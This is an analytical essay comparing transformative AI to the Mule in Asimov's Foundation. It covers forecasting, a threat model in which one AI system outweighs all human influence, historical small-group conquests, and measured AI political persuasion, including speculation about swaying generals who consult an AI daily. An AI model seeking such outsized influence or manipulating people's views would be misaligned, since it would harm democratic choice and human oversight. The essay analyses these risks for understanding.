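Few people have compared the Mule with transformative AI in print, though the comparison looks natural for anyone who worries about such AI. Transformative AI means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites that host a lot of informal writing about AI risk, don't seem to have an essay that develops the comparison, and no standard paper on AI alignment seems to rely on it. Writers who bring the Foundation stories into discussions of AI usually cast AI in a different role, most often Seldon's.

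### Where writers put AI in the story

An essay on the technology site HackerNoon, written during the COVID-19 pandemic, suggests that the best investing algorithms may rival Seldon as predictors of global behaviour, but it names a person as the disruption: "Donald Trump is our Mule." The sociologist Robert Dingwall also likens AI to Seldon rather than to the Mule. His *Isaac Asimov’s Critique of Algorithmic Thinking* (Social Science Space, 2025) compares Seldon's method to the belief that large language models can extract the rules of social life if they have enough data. For Dingwall, the Mule stands for the chance and contingency that such rules leave out.

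*AI Is the Wrong Sci-Fi Metaphor*, a 2023 post on the physics blog 4gravitons, makes the same comparison without the criticism. A language model is a formula with an enormous number of parameters, which training adjusts so that the formula predicts the rest of a text from its beginning. Psychohistory forecasts civilisations but not individuals, and similarly a model estimates how a text would typically continue, not how a particular writer will finish it. This describes well how models learn from text, but it covers less of what they do now. Developers also train them to complete tasks, and a model that has learned from success and failure is no longer just estimating what people would write.

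*Towards Asimov's Psychohistory* (2024) proposes building something like psychohistory by applying AI and topological data analysis, which looks for shapes in large data sets, to social media. So far this is a hypothesis with some early-stage models. A successful version would soon break Seldon's rule that people must not know the forecast, because social media users would be discussing it.

James Pethokoukis, who writes about economic growth, uses Foundation to argue for calm about AI in *Less ‘Dune,’ more ‘Foundation’* (2026). He complains that people who fear AI take their story from Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, in which humanity destroys its thinking machines and forbids new ones. He thinks America is in something like a Seldon Crisis after two decades of slow growth, a pandemic and a bout of inflation. He argues that AI could speed the economy up again, and that the greater danger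 is that frightened people will make rash mistakes and disrupt the recovery.

This is good advice in a Seldon Crisis, but the rulers on Terminus also kept their nerve, and the Mule caught them sitting in the Time Vault. People living through a crisis may not be able to tell whether it will end well, so Pethokoukis needs some reason to believe that America's will. One reason is that earlier technologies brought growth without ending civilisation, but the other side thinks AI will break that pattern.

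In *Dreaming in millennia*, the historian Roland Wenzlhuemer (2026) uses psychohistory to criticize longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate the most important decisions people make today. Some of its supporters use this view to argue for research on AI safety. Wenzlhuemer objects that longtermists, like Seldon, assume that causes can be traced across thousands of years. He also cites the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that the astronomical value longtermists place on preventing extinction depends on the risk being high now and soon falling almost to nothing.

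These are serious objections to arguments that multiply small probabilities by trillions of future people. They have little force against someone who expects a catastrophe within ten years, because saving the people alive today is reason enough to prevent it. That person also has more in common with a Foundation citizen who fears the Mule than with one who trusts the Plan.

### Whether one AI could outweigh everyone else

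Nobody seems to have spelled out the argument for comparing AI to the Mule. The argument is that a single AI could come to have more influence than everyone else, and that its abilities would lie outside the experience on which people base their forecasts. Nobody could therefore predict it, and plans that depend on the steady behaviour of large populations would fail, as Seldon's did.

History offers some support for the claim about influence. Several conquerors and organizations gained power through other people, as the Mule did. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with fewer than 200 men, in an empire of millions. Disease and civil war had already weakened the empire, and because its orders came from the top, whoever held the emperor could use his authority. Hernán Cortés defeated the Aztecs with the help of peoples who resented their rule. In 1917, the Bolsheviks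 took Petrograd largely by occupying its bridges, railway stations and telephone exchange. The East India Company, a trading firm, came to govern much of India with an army of mainly Indian soldiers.

These cases prove that a small group can win, but not that it usually does, since failed expeditions and plots are easier to forget. The winners also quarreled among themselves, and supporters of a rival conquistador murdered Pizarro in 1541. The Mule's converts could never have murdered him, and copies of one AI might be equally unlikely to turn on each other.

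Unlike the Mule, AI systems are numerous, and competing companies and countries build them. But the formulas for weight and correlation show that a larger number of systems does not by itself reduce the spread much. Suppose AI systems together hold half of all influence and divide it equally. A single system would leave a spread of 0.5*s* in the weighted average, where *s* is the spread of one individual. Five independent systems would leave 0.22*s*, and a hundred would leave 0.05*s*. If every pair of systems has a correlation of 0.5, however, five leave 0.39*s* and a hundred still leave 0.36*s*. A high correlation is plausible, because developers use similar methods and overlapping data, and a popular model may run as a vast number of identical copies.

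Rivals can also restrain each other, as the emperor restrained Bel Riose. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes a similar argument from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who writes that if several independent, competing agents existed after superintelligence arrived, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. But he suspects there might not be several.

The disagreement is therefore about how large a lead one developer's systems could gain. A lead of a few months might grow until competitors no longer mattered if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, but it would shrink if rivals can copy each advance quickly. The example of the conquistadors doesn't settle this, because their opponents had no time to copy them.

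### A mind the equations leave out

Asimov gave the best reason for thinking that an AI could be worse for psychohistory than the Mule. In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), Golan Trevize, a politician from Terminus, identifies an assumption of psychohistory so basic that nobody had ever stated it: that *Homo sapiens* is the only intelligent species in the Galaxy. If a very different intelligence turned up, the mathematics would not describe its behaviour, and "Seldon’s Plan would have no meaning" (quoted in Amazing Stories' *The Foundation Trilogy Reread*).

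The Mule satisfies this condition. Amazing Stories points out that he was human and still broke the Plan, and raises the question of what an alien race would do. The Mule's fondness for Bayta is a human weakness. An AI might have no such weakness, or one that no human would think to look for.

Trevize is talking about species, however, and it isn't obvious that he would include machines. His condition would be severely tested by R. Daneel Olivaw, a robot in the same novel who has secretly steered humanity for thousands of years. According to Fandom's *Foundation and Earth*, Daneel also caused the creation of psychohistory. In the finished series, then, a non-human intelligence was at work before Seldon wrote any equations, and the Plan still ran to schedule for three centuries. Asimov never took the story past the scene in which Trevize, who has just met Daneel, consoles himself that no other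 intelligence has ever impinged on humanity, "to our knowledge". Trevize then feels a twinge of trouble and avoids looking at Fallom, a child from a world whose people have altered their bodies almost beyond recognition.

Daneel, a robot, wants humanity to survive, while the Mule, a human mutant, wants an empire. Going by these two, a non-human mind that is trying to keep society on course can disrupt a forecast less than a human mind that isn't. An AI's goals would matter at least as much as what it is made of, and alignment researchers work on those goals.

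Transformative AI would also threaten Seldon's forecast even if every machine did exactly as its owner asked, because it would by definition break the stable-society assumption, which the Mule did not affect. For example, a forecaster who assumes that an economy can grow only as fast as its workforce and tools allow will be wrong once firms can add workers by buying computers.

Past experience offers some guidance about such an AI. The industrial revolution brought change on that scale, though one case is a poor basis for statistics. Language models also learn from what people have written, including their biases and beliefs, as *The Voice* (2024) emphasises, so they often respond much as people do in ordinary situations. This similarity only partly helps a forecaster, who may observe years of familiar behaviour without ever seeing the system in the unusual situation where it would act differently.

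### Predicting its acts and predicting its arrival

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a smarter-than-human system will do, even if they know its final goals. He offers a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict the system's decisions, she could make the same decisions herself, so she would be as intelligent as the system. But the system is by definition more intelligent than any person, so she cannot predict it. His example is the chess computer Deep Blue, whose developers knew that it would try to win but did not know which moves it would choose.

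The proof rules out, at most, complete prediction. A beginner can predict that a grandmaster will recapture a queen without being able to play like one. Yampolskiy accepts that people may still predict such systems statistically, at better than chance. He also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied physical processes that nobody can predict in detail without simulating every step and found that some are predictable at a coarser scale. Asimov's gas is predictable in the same sense.

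Outcomes can also be easier to predict than acts because a capable agent, unlike a gas, notices when it has strayed from its goal and corrects itself. So someone who cannot guess a single move by a chess program can safely bet on the result, provided she knows the program is playing to win.

Bostrom thinks forecasters can learn a lot from this kind of reasoning. Replying to Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer and mathematician, he was not at all sure that superintelligence would put "an opaque wall across the future", as Vinge thought. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and to rearrange matter to suit its values. Since people will build it, they should be able to influence those values, so a forecaster could list the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time and work out what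 kind of world each would lead to.

The weak point is inferring the machine's values from its builders'. If developers cannot reliably give an AI the values they intend, a list of their own values may leave out the one the AI acts on. Even a complete list would only give scenarios, without dates or probabilities. Seldon would have found that inadequate, but it could still help people decide what to prepare for.

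Forecasters publish and revise dates for the arrival of advanced AI, whereas nobody on Terminus had predicted a mind-controlling conqueror. Earlier in 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after his previous forecast. A colleague's forecast moved by a similar amount. The group defines the milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up its AI ones.

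These forecasters expect something large within a few years, but they can't date it precisely, since their estimate moved by more than a year in three months. The public is also familiar with the idea. In a *Politico* poll from September 2026 that Pethokoukis cites, 63 per cent of Americans thought AI could one day destroy humanity. The arrival of powerful AI would therefore not be a black swan for most observers, though something it did afterwards might be.

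The Mule's case was nearly the opposite. His arrival surprised everyone, but once the Second Foundation knew what he was looking for, it could predict his actions well enough to lay a false trail and wait for him at the end of it.

### Influence over minds

None of this involves the Mule's power over feelings. *The Voice* comes close by comparing generative AI to the Bene Gesserit, a sisterhood in *Dune* that plants myths in whole populations and can command people with a trained tone of voice. It says AI models have the patience, reach and subtlety to approach these techniques, and warns that malicious users could direct them at governments or religions. The warning gives little indication of how large the effect would be.

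In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how much talking with a language model changes people's political opinions. In three experiments with nearly 77,000 British adults, 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants talked with a model and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group. The most persuasive combination of methods moved opinion by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Where the researchers checked again a month later, roughly 40 per cent of the effect remained.

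Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and telling it how to argue made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made much less difference. The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. The more recent *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) suggests that skilled people no longer have the advantage.

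These effects are large for political persuasion, but they fall far short of the Mule's. The 16-point shift in opinion mostly fades within a month, whereas the Mule makes his converts permanently loyal. The models also persuade by giving people reasons, some of them false, while the Mule works directly on their feelings.

Because of that difference, the experiments are no evidence against the constant-response assumption in Mis's diagnosis. People who hear a stream of plausible claims, change their minds somewhat and then drift back are reacting as people always have. The definition of psychohistory that Dingwall quotes covers reactions to "fixed social and economic stimuli", and persuasive AI changes the stimuli. Seldon could have allowed for that in principle, but only if he had foreseen the technology.

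Modest effects can upset an aggregate forecast if they all point the same way. If an AI talked to a tenth of an electorate and moved each person by 16 points, the average would shift by 1.6 points, however large the electorate. A month later, with 40 per cent of the effect remaining, the shift would be about 0.6 points, enough to decide a close vote. Real campaigns would probably achieve less, because the participants had agreed to sit through a conversation and most voters have not, and the other side can use AI too. On the other hand, an experiment with a single conversation doesn't measure the effect of months of talk with one trusted assistant.

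The Mule won his empire through warlords and admirals, not by shifting average opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues tested ordinary adults on policy questions, so their results don't show how far an AI could sway a general who asks its advice every day.
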